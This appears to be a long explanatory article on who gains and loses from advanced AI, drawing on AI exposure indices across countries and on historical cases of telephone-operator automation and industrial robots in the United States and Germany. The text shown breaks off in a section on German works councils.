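# Who gains and who loses from advanced AI: unequal effects across countries, regions and social groups

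## Why one technology affects groups differently

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means systems that can do a large share of the cognitive work people do for pay, such as drafting, programming, analysing documents and answering customers. It includes today's strongest language models, as well as agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Economists study how much richer or poorer such a technology makes the world as a whole, and also its distributional effects, meaning how the gains and losses fall across countries, regions and social groups. A country can grow richer on average while some of its towns, occupations or age groups grow poorer. Effects can also cross borders, as when software written in California reduces what a company pays an office in Manila.

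By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February of that year, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. These figures use different standards of success, but the models have clearly improved. The report also described AI's abilities as jagged, meaning that leading systems do some very hard things well and fail at others that look simple.

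Some of the people building advanced AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within a few years. *It's Soon* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Both lead work on the technology they are forecasting. Who would gain depends on who owns AGI, who can use it and who can live without a wage, none of which can be inferred from a forecast of when it will arrive.

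### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

An AI system has the same abilities and faults wherever it is used. A model that can help a novice write malicious software can do so in Norway or Niger, and a model that invents legal citations is a danger to any court. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on the labour market. Developers can test for many of the abilities behind these risks before release, but the tests cannot show how much harm a particular group will suffer, because that also depends on the group.

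Disaster researchers use the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability to explain why the same event harms some groups more than others. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, defines a hazard as a process or activity that may cause injury, damage or disruption. People and assets are exposed if they are located where the hazard can strike. Their vulnerability is the set of physical, social and economic characteristics that make them more susceptible to harm. Disaster risk depends on how all three interact. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard, but nobody is exposed to it. If the same earthquake struck two cities, it would kill more people in the one with weaker buildings.

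Climate scientists use the same division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) advised authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change not to write "flood risk" when they mean only that floods will become more frequent. Risk can fall even as floods become more frequent if people move uphill or build defences. Each of the three components can change over time, and a study that holds one fixed should state that assumption.

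The terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability apply fairly directly to AI and work. The hazard is an AI system's ability to do a task that someone is now paid to do. Exposure is the share of a job's, a group's or a country's work that AI could do or speed up. Vulnerability is whatever makes it hard to recover from losing work, such as having no savings, no unemployment insurance, no other employer nearby, or skills that are useful in only one industry. Labour economists call the opposite adaptive capacity.

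Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, applied a version of this scheme to whole societies facing AI-assisted cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. For cyberattacks, vulnerability includes a country's reliance on digital services. Coping capacity includes the supply of security professionals who can respond to an attack, and adaptive capacity includes longer-term measures such as training and secure software design. When they tried the framework on Australia, they could not tell whether the country's preparations were adequate, because they had no agreed standard or scores for other countries to compare them with.

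The analogy with disasters is imperfect, mainly because AI also brings benefits. Reisinger and colleagues reserve the word "risk" for adverse consequences, and they note that climate scientists adopted a neutral term, "climatic impact driver", for changes that may help or hurt depending on who is affected. An AI capability is a driver in this sense. A system that drafts contracts may threaten a junior lawyer but help a small firm that could never afford a lawyer. Unlike an earthquake, an AI system also has effects that depend on people's decisions about whether to deploy it, at what price and for what purpose.

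### The channels

The most obvious reason for unequal effects is that people do different tasks. A payroll clerk spends the day on work that a language model can do, but a bricklayer living on the same street does not. Location also matters because jobs cluster. If an insurance office is a town's main employer and cuts its staff, the people it lets go compete for the same few vacancies, and local shops lose customers.

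Trade spreads the effects of AI across borders. If a company in Chicago adopts AI and cancels a contract with a foreign supplier, the supplier's workers can lose their jobs even if nobody in their country has bought the system. Households that receive money from migrants similarly depend on another country's labour market.

Access to AI determines who can benefit from it. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* links the gap to missing "complements": internet connections and other reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages.

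Ownership matters because income from AI goes partly to workers who use it and partly to the owners of AI capital, meaning the chips, data centres, models and company shares that earn money from it. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) call this the capital income channel in *Gen-AI*, a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, and expect it to widen inequality because high earners hold most of the assets. Ownership is even more concentrated between countries. The World Bank points out that a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres, but adds that other countries can adapt the finished models without spending billions to build their own.

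Public support takes effect after people lose their jobs. Unemployment insurance, retraining and health cover that does not depend on having a job all reduce the harm from a given number of job losses, without changing the technology itself.

These channels can offset or reinforce each other. A programmer whose work is highly exposed to AI may own shares in the company that makes it, have a year's savings and live in a city with many employers. A freelance translator in a poor country may be just as exposed but have no shares or savings and few local employers.

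### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments, answers suppliers' questions and looks out for fraud. An AI system that reads and enters invoices takes over one of these tasks. This is called displacement, and on its own it reduces the employer's need for clerks.

Several other effects work in the opposite direction. If the system also flags unusual invoices for the clerk to investigate, it makes the clerk better at catching fraud, an effect called complementarity. If bookkeeping becomes cheaper, firms may buy more of it, so there is more of the work that still needs a person. Economists call this the productivity effect. Someone may also have to do the new work of checking the system's entries or correcting its errors. Whether the number of clerks rises or falls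 depends on which effects are stronger.

The same AI can reduce employment or leave it unchanged, depending on demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a large call centre that introduced generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code, images or speech on request. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the centre's agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. If a centre with 100 agents made the same gain and call volume stayed the same, about 87 agents could handle the work (100 divided by 1.15). If cheaper service led clients to buy 15% more of it, all 100 would keep their jobs.

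The less experienced agents in the call centre gained most. A tool that lifts beginners towards the level of veterans helps the beginners but also makes the veterans' experience less scarce. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, list this "expertise-leveling" change as one of five types of technological change. The other four make workers more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks or create new tasks. They consider only new tasks unambiguously good for workers, because these generate demand for human expertise that did not exist before.

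Automation's effect on workers may depend as much on which tasks it removes as on how many. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Some automation removes a job's simpler tasks and leaves work that demands more expertise, while other automation removes the expert tasks and leaves work that many more people could do. Only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and job losses.

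In the IMF study, Cazzaniga and colleagues tried to account for complementarity, meaning whether AI would tend to support workers or replace them. They estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging market economies and 26% in low-income countries. They then assessed complementarity from the social, ethical and physical setting of each occupation. For instance, a judge's tasks overlap heavily with what a language model can do, but few societies would accept a verdict without a human judge responsible for it. On this basis, about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies could suffer and the rest could benefit. This estimate dates from January 2024, before capable AI agents, and depends partly on what people find acceptable, which may change.

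### Measuring a country's exposure

To compare countries, researchers need a single number for each. Murugan and colleagues define national exposure as the average exposure of a country's occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

n = Σ(c · e) / Σc

Here e is an occupation's exposure score, c is the number of people in it, and Σ is the sum over all occupations. Suppose there are only three occupations, with scores of 0.6 for office work, 0.3 for sales and 0.1 for farming. Country A has mostly office workers and country B mostly farmers.

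| Occupation | Exposure score | Workforce in A | Contribution in A | Workforce in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.6 | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Sales | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.06 |
| Farming | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.07 |
| National exposure | | | **0.46** | | **0.19** |

The AI is the same in both countries and so are the occupation scores. Only the mix of jobs differs.

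The real scores come from Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. They took a representative sample of 2,861 tasks from a Polish database of 29,753 occupational tasks and asked 1,640 workers to judge the sampled tasks' potential for automation. After experts reviewed the answers, the researchers trained a model on the corrected judgements, used it to predict scores for the tasks in an international list of occupations, and averaged the scores within each occupation. Murugan and colleagues combined the results into 40 broad occupational groups and matched them to ILO employment figures for 141 countries. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing because they lack suitable data.

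Luxembourg has the highest exposure score at 0.37, about 2.6 times that of Burundi, which has the lowest at 0.14. The United States scores 0.32 and India 0.22. Luxembourg ranks first because it has a very large financial sector, while subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69% of Burundi's low total. Across all the countries, the share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation. That share is 61% in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Differences in occupation also make women more exposed than men in 91% of the countries with usable data.

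Small differences in the index deserve little weight. Somalia scores slightly higher (0.259) than the Philippines (0.252), despite the Philippines' large call-centre industry. The index is also based on numbers of workers, not their pay. In India, the 14% of workers in white-collar jobs earn about 30% of all wages, so a shock to office work there would affect a larger share of national income than of employment.

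Murugan and colleagues checked the index against data on AI use from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Countries with higher exposure use more AI, and exposure alone explains between 61% and 81% of the variation in use, depending on the company. But once they accounted for white-collar share and national income, the index explained almost no additional variation. It is therefore best read as a summary of the kinds of work a country's people do.

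### Why exposure is not job loss

An exposure score measures which tasks AI could do or speed up. Before anyone loses a job, an employer has to adopt the system, make it work reliably, reorganise the remaining tasks and then find that it needs fewer people. Law, cost, customers' preferences or workers can stop this process at any point. Shao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks and identified some that AI could do but that workers did not want automated.

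Exposure to AI is still informative about changes in employment. Lund and colleagues cite Dominski and Lee (2025), who rated occupations' exposure to successive generations of AI and compared American employment in late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. Occupations with 10 points more exposure had declines in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. This is an association over a short and unusual period, and it does not establish how much work would be lost at a given level of exposure elsewhere.

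Exposure scores have weaknesses. The most widely used set comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), which counted a task as exposed if a language model tool could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It estimated that 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Those figures describe the models of early 2023. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such measurements quickly become less valid as AI improves, and that researchers should ground them in outside evidence and repeat them regularly.

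Scores for occupations' exposure to AI are hard to reproduce. Yin and colleagues (2026), cited by Lund and colleagues, had three newer AI models grade the same occupations using the 2023 rubric. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. They disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Judgement and relationships matter a lot in these jobs, and a list of separate tasks describes the work poorly.

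The ranking of countries by exposure seems more reliable than the exposure figures themselves. When Murugan and colleagues replaced the ILO scores with two alternatives, the national rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 (1 would mean an identical order). By contrast, Frank and colleagues (2025) found that exposure scores from the past decade correlate weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. The findings probably differ because Murugan and colleagues compared recent scores built around generative AI, while Frank and colleagues included older ones built around earlier technologies. Any recent score rates office work high and farming low, which is enough to rank countries but much less helpful for ranking occupations within a country.

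The method used to measure exposure to AI can change who appears to need help. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) proposes a measure under which 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 4.7% under a standard benchmark. Most of the proportional drop comes from adjusting the scores to observed use of Anthropic's model Claude, whose users tend to do well-paid office work. A government that allocated retraining money by the new measure would give a larger share to higher-paid workers than one that used the benchmark.

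International comparisons of AI exposure assume that people with the same job title do the same tasks everywhere. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) tests this assumption using skills surveys. It finds that workers in developing countries do substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind most exposed to generative AI, even in occupations rated as highly exposed. Standard scores therefore overstate exposure in poorer countries, and the true exposure gap between Luxembourg and Burundi is probably wider than 2.6 to 1.

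### When lower exposure means greater harm

Low exposure to AI does not by itself mean that poorer countries and less exposed groups have less to fear, because the harm also depends on what happens to workers who lose their jobs. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 workers, and in both, one exposed worker in ten loses their job to AI. People in the first group have savings and other employers nearby, so those who lose their jobs soon find other work and lose 20% of their pay over the year. People in the second group have neither, and those who lose their jobs lose 80%.

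| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exposed workers | 400 | 200 |
| Workers who lose their jobs | 40 | 20 |
| Loss per displaced worker, in annual wages | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total loss, in annual wages | **8** | **16** |

A group's total loss is the product of the number of workers, the share exposed, the chance that an exposed worker loses their job, and the loss per displaced worker. The second group has half the exposure of the first but twice the total loss, because each displaced worker loses four times as much.

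The comparison also depends on the unit, which here is annual wages at each group's own rate of pay. If the second group earns half as much as the first, a study that added up dollars would find equal losses, even though each displaced worker in the second group has lost four-fifths of a year's income. Natural disasters show a similar pattern. According to PreventionWeb, the largest economic losses occur in rich countries, while the human cost falls overwhelmingly on low- and middle-income ones.

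In the United States, the workers most exposed to AI tend to be relatively well placed to adapt, according to Manning and Aguirre (2026), who compared occupations' exposure with workers' savings, transferable skills, mobility and age. Lund and colleagues point to exceptions in that study, concentrated in particular occupations and regions where workers are highly exposed but have little means to adapt. Cazzaniga and colleagues found a related divide by education in Britain and Brazil. University graduates there have historically moved fairly easily from the kinds of jobs that AI may displace into the kinds it is more likely to support, while people without higher education have done so less.

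## Telephone operators in the United States, 1920 to 1940

Between 1920 and 1940 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), then the largest employer in the United States, replaced most of its local operators with machines in the cities where it introduced dial telephones. Economists can trace the consequences unusually well because the machines did one specific job and arrived in each city on a known date, and the census recorded people's occupations before and after. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these records to study incumbents (women who already worked as operators) separately from later cohorts (young women who reached working age after the machines arrived).

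### The operators and the machines

An operator sat at a switchboard and connected callers by plugging wires into jacks. About 135,000 people did this work for telephone companies in 1920. Roughly 90% of them were white, American-born women, most aged 25 or under. According to a history by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, telephone companies had tried men and boys first but came to see women as cheaper and more polite, patient and reliable. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

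In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Many more held the job at some point, because up to 40% of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some time between 1910 and 1940. Most stayed briefly, but some made a career of it when few careers were open to women.

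*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) shows from company records that AT&T automated because its network was growing. A network of N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have over a billion. In a large city, calls passed through more operators, each operator had more switchboard positions to learn, and costs rose faster than the number of customers.

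With a dial telephone, callers placed local calls themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit. A company spent two or three years preparing an exchange for the conversion to dial, known as a cutover, and then moved the wires in a few minutes. The company still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and it tended to give this more complex work to older, experienced women. It also needed technicians to maintain the equipment, but these were nearly all men.

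### Comparing cities before and after the change

Feigenbaum and Gross studied how the machines affected young women's employment by comparing places that switched to dial at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. The Great Depression, longer schooling and other national changes would affect both towns, but between those dates only Lawrence had lost its local operators' jobs to the machines. Simply comparing employment in 1920 and 1940 would mix up the effect of the machines with those national changes.

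They collected cutover dates from AT&T's archives and from more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover by 1940. They left larger cities out of the main analysis because those changed over exchange by exchange, with no single date to use. The method, called difference-in-differences, amounts to a subtraction:

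effect = (change in cities that switched) − (change over the same years in cities that had not)

The comparison is valid only if the two sets of cities would otherwise have followed the same path. Bigger cities switched earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed cities of different sizes to follow different trends. They also checked that young women's employment, schooling and marriage rates had been moving in parallel before the cutovers. Telephone companies might have automated where labour was scarce and displaced women could easily find work, but controlling for each city's expected employment growth did not change the results.

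When a city's telephone exchange cut over to dial service, the number of young, white, American-born women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of the group's jobs in the city. Because turnover was high, the cutover may have closed off an entry-level job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected cohorts.

### Following women who changed their names

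To find out what happened to the incumbent operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart. Researchers usually match people by name, birthplace and year of birth, which fails for women who marry and take a new surname. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used FamilySearch, a public genealogy website where people attach census entries and marriage records to their ancestors' pages. Descendants who know a woman's maiden name can link her records from before and after her marriage.

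The researchers found a little over a third of the operators on the genealogy site, and about half of those had an entry from the next census attached, which left 27,473 women out of about 157,000. Women with interested descendants may differ from those without, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to trace. They also found that a woman's chance of appearing in the sample did not depend on whether her city had switched to dial service, so gaps in the genealogy are unlikely to explain the results.

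The study also compares about three-quarters of the operators with working women who lived in the same neighbourhood and matched them in age, race, birthplace, marital status and whether they had children. In cities that kept manual switching, operators were 24.6 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be working as operators ten years later. In cities that automated it, the gap was 15.9 points. The difference of 8.7 points is the estimated effect of automation, and it means that about a third of the women who would have stayed in the occupation did not.

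### Two groups, two outcomes

| Estimated effect of a cutover | Later cohorts, aged 16 to 25 | Incumbent operators, ten years on |
|---|---|---|
| Share working as telephone operators | −0.7 points | −9 points |
| Share in any paid work | +0.03 points (no detectable change) | −4 points (−7 for those over 25) |
| Typical pay in the occupations of those who worked | −1% (−2% at ages 16 to 20) | −5% |

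The later cohorts worked at about the same rate as they would have without the machines. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share rose by 0.8 points in restaurant work and by 0.5 points among typists, stenographers and secretaries. Some other occupations had to gain because shares add up to 100%, but restaurants would have gained less than 0.1 points if the women had spread out in proportion to existing jobs. Women in their early twenties often moved into office jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often became waitresses, which paid less.

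The estimate for overall employment has a wide margin of error, from about −0.8 to +0.9 points. The loss of operator jobs was only 0.7 points, so an equal fall in overall employment is unlikely but possible. The evidence on wages is weaker still. The census first asked about them in 1940, and although Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

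Incumbent operators did worse, especially the older ones. Among those over 25, the cutover reduced the share still working a decade later by about 7 percentage points. Incumbents of all ages who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. This comparison uses the median earnings of women in each occupation, so it misses any pay cuts within an occupation. Very few incumbents found other work in the telephone industry or at the private switchboards of hotels and offices.

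In 1933, the US Women's Bureau published a survey of 78 displaced operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, some in other cities, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less than before.

### How an average can hide the loss

A city's employment rate would have shown almost none of the cutover's effect on operators. Suppose 10,000 women work in a city and 200 of them are operators. If the cutover leaves 4% of those operators out of work ten years later, that is 8 women, or 0.08% of the city's working women. The margin of error in the estimate for young women is about ten times that share.

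The group of women aged 16 to 25 also changes from one census to the next. An operator who was 20 in 1920 was 30 by the next census and had left the group. A younger woman who had never worked at a switchboard had entered it, and perhaps worked as a typist. The employment rate of young women can therefore recover fully even if no displaced operator finds a job.

The average is still correct. Far more women reached working age after the cutovers than lost jobs in them, and it matters that these younger women found work. But their gains did nothing to compensate the women who lost jobs, and a 35-year-old operator had spent years acquiring skills that only a telephone company would pay for. The harm fell mostly on the women already at the switchboards, although people at the time feared for the prospects of future generations, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross,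 2020), the working-paper version of the study.

### Why the later cohorts found work

The telephone system did not create the replacement jobs. Switching to dial service usually came with higher telephone charges, and dialling saved a typical business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Young white women also do not appear to have pushed other groups out of restaurant and office jobs, since their share of those jobs did not rise.

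Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They suggest, for example, that a doctor might have wanted a stenographer to take notes on patients but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. The evidence is partly indirect, because they reached this explanation by ruling out others. They also did not find a similar spread of waitressing into new industries.

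The recovery also depended on the local economy. In the cities hit hardest by the early Depression, employment among young women did fall after a cutover. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also absorbed young women less easily.

### How far the case carries over to AI

Individual cities changed to dial service abruptly, but the country as a whole took decades. An inventor built the first mechanical switch in 1889, AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, and the last local exchange converted to dial in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to the links between switching and the rest of the business. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped confused customers. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which a numbered dial could not handle until AT&T put letters next to the digits. In small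 towns, the machines did not pay for themselves until the technology improved or the town grew.

Cities switched to automatic exchanges gradually, so only some were losing operators' jobs at any one time, and a displaced woman could look for work in a city that had not yet switched. Women already working as operators when their city switched did become somewhat more likely to move away. Telephone companies also had years of notice, and turnover was so high that they could in principle have cut much of their staff by not replacing the women who left.

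Generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did, according to Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, who modelled what happens when the same number of people lose their jobs over a shorter period. In his model, displaced workers join a queue for retraining. The number who finish each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. When the queue is short, M rises almost in line with U. When it is long, M approaches Z and cannot go higher, so each person waits longer. Those who do finish arrive in a rush, which temporarily lowers wages in the jobs that take them. Both effects make it more tempting to give up and retire or claim disability benefits.

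Levy Yeyati compared two transitions in which machines take over the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one. In the slower transition, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% in the faster one. The 8% is a benchmark from data on displaced workers, while the 26% comes from a simulation that assumes retraining capacity stays fixed. The increase would be smaller if a government expanded retraining in time. Still, in the model, speed alone can increase the harm and concentrate it on workers who are waiting for retraining when the queue is longest.

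Feigenbaum and Gross are more optimistic about timing, arguing that operators' jobs disappeared more suddenly than most jobs at risk today, which should give future workers longer to choose other careers. That was a reasonable view in early 2024, but the pace of adoption since then makes it less certain. Their history of AT&T offers some support for their argument, since a complicated business may also have to change its other operations before an AI system can take over one task.

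AI can also do a wider range of work than the dial could. Connecting calls was nearly all of a local operator's job, so the dial left her little to do. Most jobs involve a wider mix of tasks, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks without eliminating the jobs. On the other hand, a mechanical switch could not type a letter or take dictation, so women it kept out of operator jobs could do clerical work instead. Language models can do much of the work in both occupations, and clerical jobs are now among the most exposed to AI.

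Clerical work was also expanding quickly. About 20% of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did by 1950. Comparing cities removes this national trend from the estimates but does not show that later cohorts would have done as well without it, and the results from the Depression suggest they might not have. The age pattern may not carry over to AI either. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that large firms adopting an AI coding assistant at first adjusted through hiring rather than departures, with fewer entry-level openings.

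The later cohorts in the study were white, American-born women, who could enter jobs that employers closed to others. Black women could not become operators and had a narrower choice of other work. Feigenbaum and Gross's finding that young women recovered so well therefore comes from a group with better access to the growing occupations than many of their neighbours. Some offices also refused to hire married women, which may have limited the options of older operators especially, though Feigenbaum and Gross did not test this.

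## Industrial robots in the United States, Germany and Latin America

Industrial robots spread through factories in many countries from the early 1990s, so economists can compare how the same machines affected workers in different places. Most of the data come from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that surveys robot suppliers. It counts a machine as an industrial robot if it runs automatically, can be reprogrammed and can do several kinds of task. These robots weld, paint, assemble and pack. Looms and lifts do not qualify because each has only one purpose.

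According to *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the number of robots in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers used 38% of them and electronics firms 15%, while most service industries had almost none. How much robots affected a town therefore depended heavily on what its factories made.

### Estimating a town's exposure

Telephone exchanges switched to dial on known dates, but nobody recorded how many robots each town had. Economists instead use the shift-share method, which combines national figures on robots with local figures on jobs:

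E = Σ(s · r)

Here E is a town's exposure to robots, s is an industry's share of the town's jobs before the robots arrived, and r is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers nationally. The sum covers all industries. Suppose there are three industries and two towns.

| Industry | New robots per 1,000 workers | Share of jobs in A | Contribution in A | Share of jobs in B | Contribution in B |
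|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Food processing | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Services | 0 | 60% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Exposure | | | **3.2** | | **0.4** |

If the share of people in work then falls by 1.4 percentage points more in A than in B, dividing 1.4 by the difference in exposure (2.8) gives an estimated fall of half a percentage point for each additional robot per thousand workers. Actual studies compare hundreds of places at once and adjust for differences in age, education and trade. They also have to assume that an industry's factories bought robots at the same rate everywhere.

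The main weakness of the method is that it can attribute to robots the effects of other changes in the same industries. In the American data, car making's share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure. If car plants had closed in those years because buyers preferred foreign models, the towns around them would have lost jobs, and a simple shift-share estimate would have counted those losses as an effect of robots.

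Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to rule out a coincidence in several ways. They measured r from robot adoption in five European countries that were ahead of the United States, so that decisions peculiar to American firms would not affect it. They found that the places most exposed to robots after 1990 had not been falling behind between 1970 and 1990. The estimated effects of robots in car making and in other industries were similar, and controlling for imports from China made little difference. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they cannot exclude some other shock that hit the same industries in Europe and America just as the robots arrived.

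### Local and national losses in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo used data from 1990 to 2007 to compare 722 commuting zones in the mainland United States, groups of counties that approximate local labour markets. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work in a zone by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. That is about six fewer jobs per robot. The figure includes jobs outside the factories, because people who lose income spend less in local shops and on local builders.

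The national estimates are only about half as large, at 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages. The difference comes from benefits that reach the whole country. If robots lower the price of cars made in Michigan, buyers in Oregon have more to spend on other things, and the carmaker's profits go to shareholders in every state. A comparison between zones misses gains that all of them share, because it measures only how much worse the exposed zones did than the rest.

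Acemoglu and Restrepo needed an economic model to estimate the shared gains. They assumed, for instance, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by about 30%. With this model, they estimated that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally. American firms added about 120,000 robots over the period, which implies 756,000 lost jobs using the local estimate and about 400,000 using the national one. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures because these depend on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

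The local estimate is more relevant to people living in exposed zones. A laid-off welder in Detroit benefits from cheaper cars only as much as any other buyer, but has also lost a wage. Exposure was highest in Detroit, and the top 1% also included Lansing and Saginaw in Michigan, Defiance and Lorain in Ohio, and Wilmington in Delaware. Exposure rose by 5 to 10 robots per thousand workers in parts of the industrial Midwest and Texas, compared with less than 0.7 in much of the country.

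Within the exposed zones, most job losses were in manual occupations such as machinist, assembler, welder and material handler. Men's employment fell more than women's (0.57 points against 0.34 for the same increase in exposure). Men mostly lost factory jobs, while women's employment fell more outside manufacturing, which fits a drop in local spending. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the distribution, but among workers without a college degree the losses extended almost to the top of the distribution.

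Even people with postgraduate degrees had no detectable gains in the exposed zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this surprising because earlier computer technologies had tended to help the highly educated. They suggest that robots do little to make highly educated workers more productive, and that local firms serving a poorer population need fewer of these workers.

Over a longer period, ending in 2014, the estimated employment loss per robot is smaller and the wage loss is larger. Employment may have partly recovered because wages in the affected zones kept falling. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, found that some groups of workers without college degrees gained employment as robots spread in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. The Midwest still had at least twice the robot intensity of most other regions.

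### Germany: the same machines, a different result

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, so it should have lost more jobs if robots reduced employment everywhere. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the shift-share method to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. It used social security records for almost all private employees to follow individuals from job to job. The most exposed places were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi make cars.

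They found no detectable effect on total employment. In the estimate with the most controls, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 0.07%, with a margin of error from roughly −0.3% to +0.4%. The local estimate for the United States is equivalent to a fall of about 1%, well outside that range.

In *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs. But counties exposed to robots gained a similar number of service jobs, mainly in firms that sell services to other businesses. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no clear gains in other local industries to offset the factory losses.

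Workers already employed in industries exposed to robots became more likely to stay with their employer. Many left the work that the robots took over for another occupation in the same plant, typically a better-paid and less routine one, an option that few of the displaced telephone operators had.

Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their plant earned more, while those who had to change plants or leave manufacturing had large losses and did not easily recover. Robots thus widened the gap between people who had started out in similar jobs, but not the gap between university graduates and everyone else. Managers and technical scientists gained, and machine operators tended to lose.

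The fall in manufacturing employment came mostly from factories hiring fewer young people. In the 2017 version of their study, Dauth and colleagues attributed the whole decline to fewer openings for new entrants, who started their careers in services instead. By contrast, when telephone companies brought in machines, existing workers bore the loss and later cohorts did as well as before.

Employment figures alone cannot show how much the young Germans lost. In exposed areas, more of them went to university and fewer took vocational training, and Dauth and colleagues think the long-run effect on them could even be positive. A service job at 20 may pay less than a job at a car plant, but a degree may make up for it later.

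### Why German incumbents kept their jobs

Many German workplaces have a works council, which employees elect to represent them to management. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, combined plants' records of robot adoption with employees' job histories. When a plant introduced robots, its workers were less likely to lose their jobs if it had a council. Older workers, who would have had the most trouble finding another employer, benefited most.

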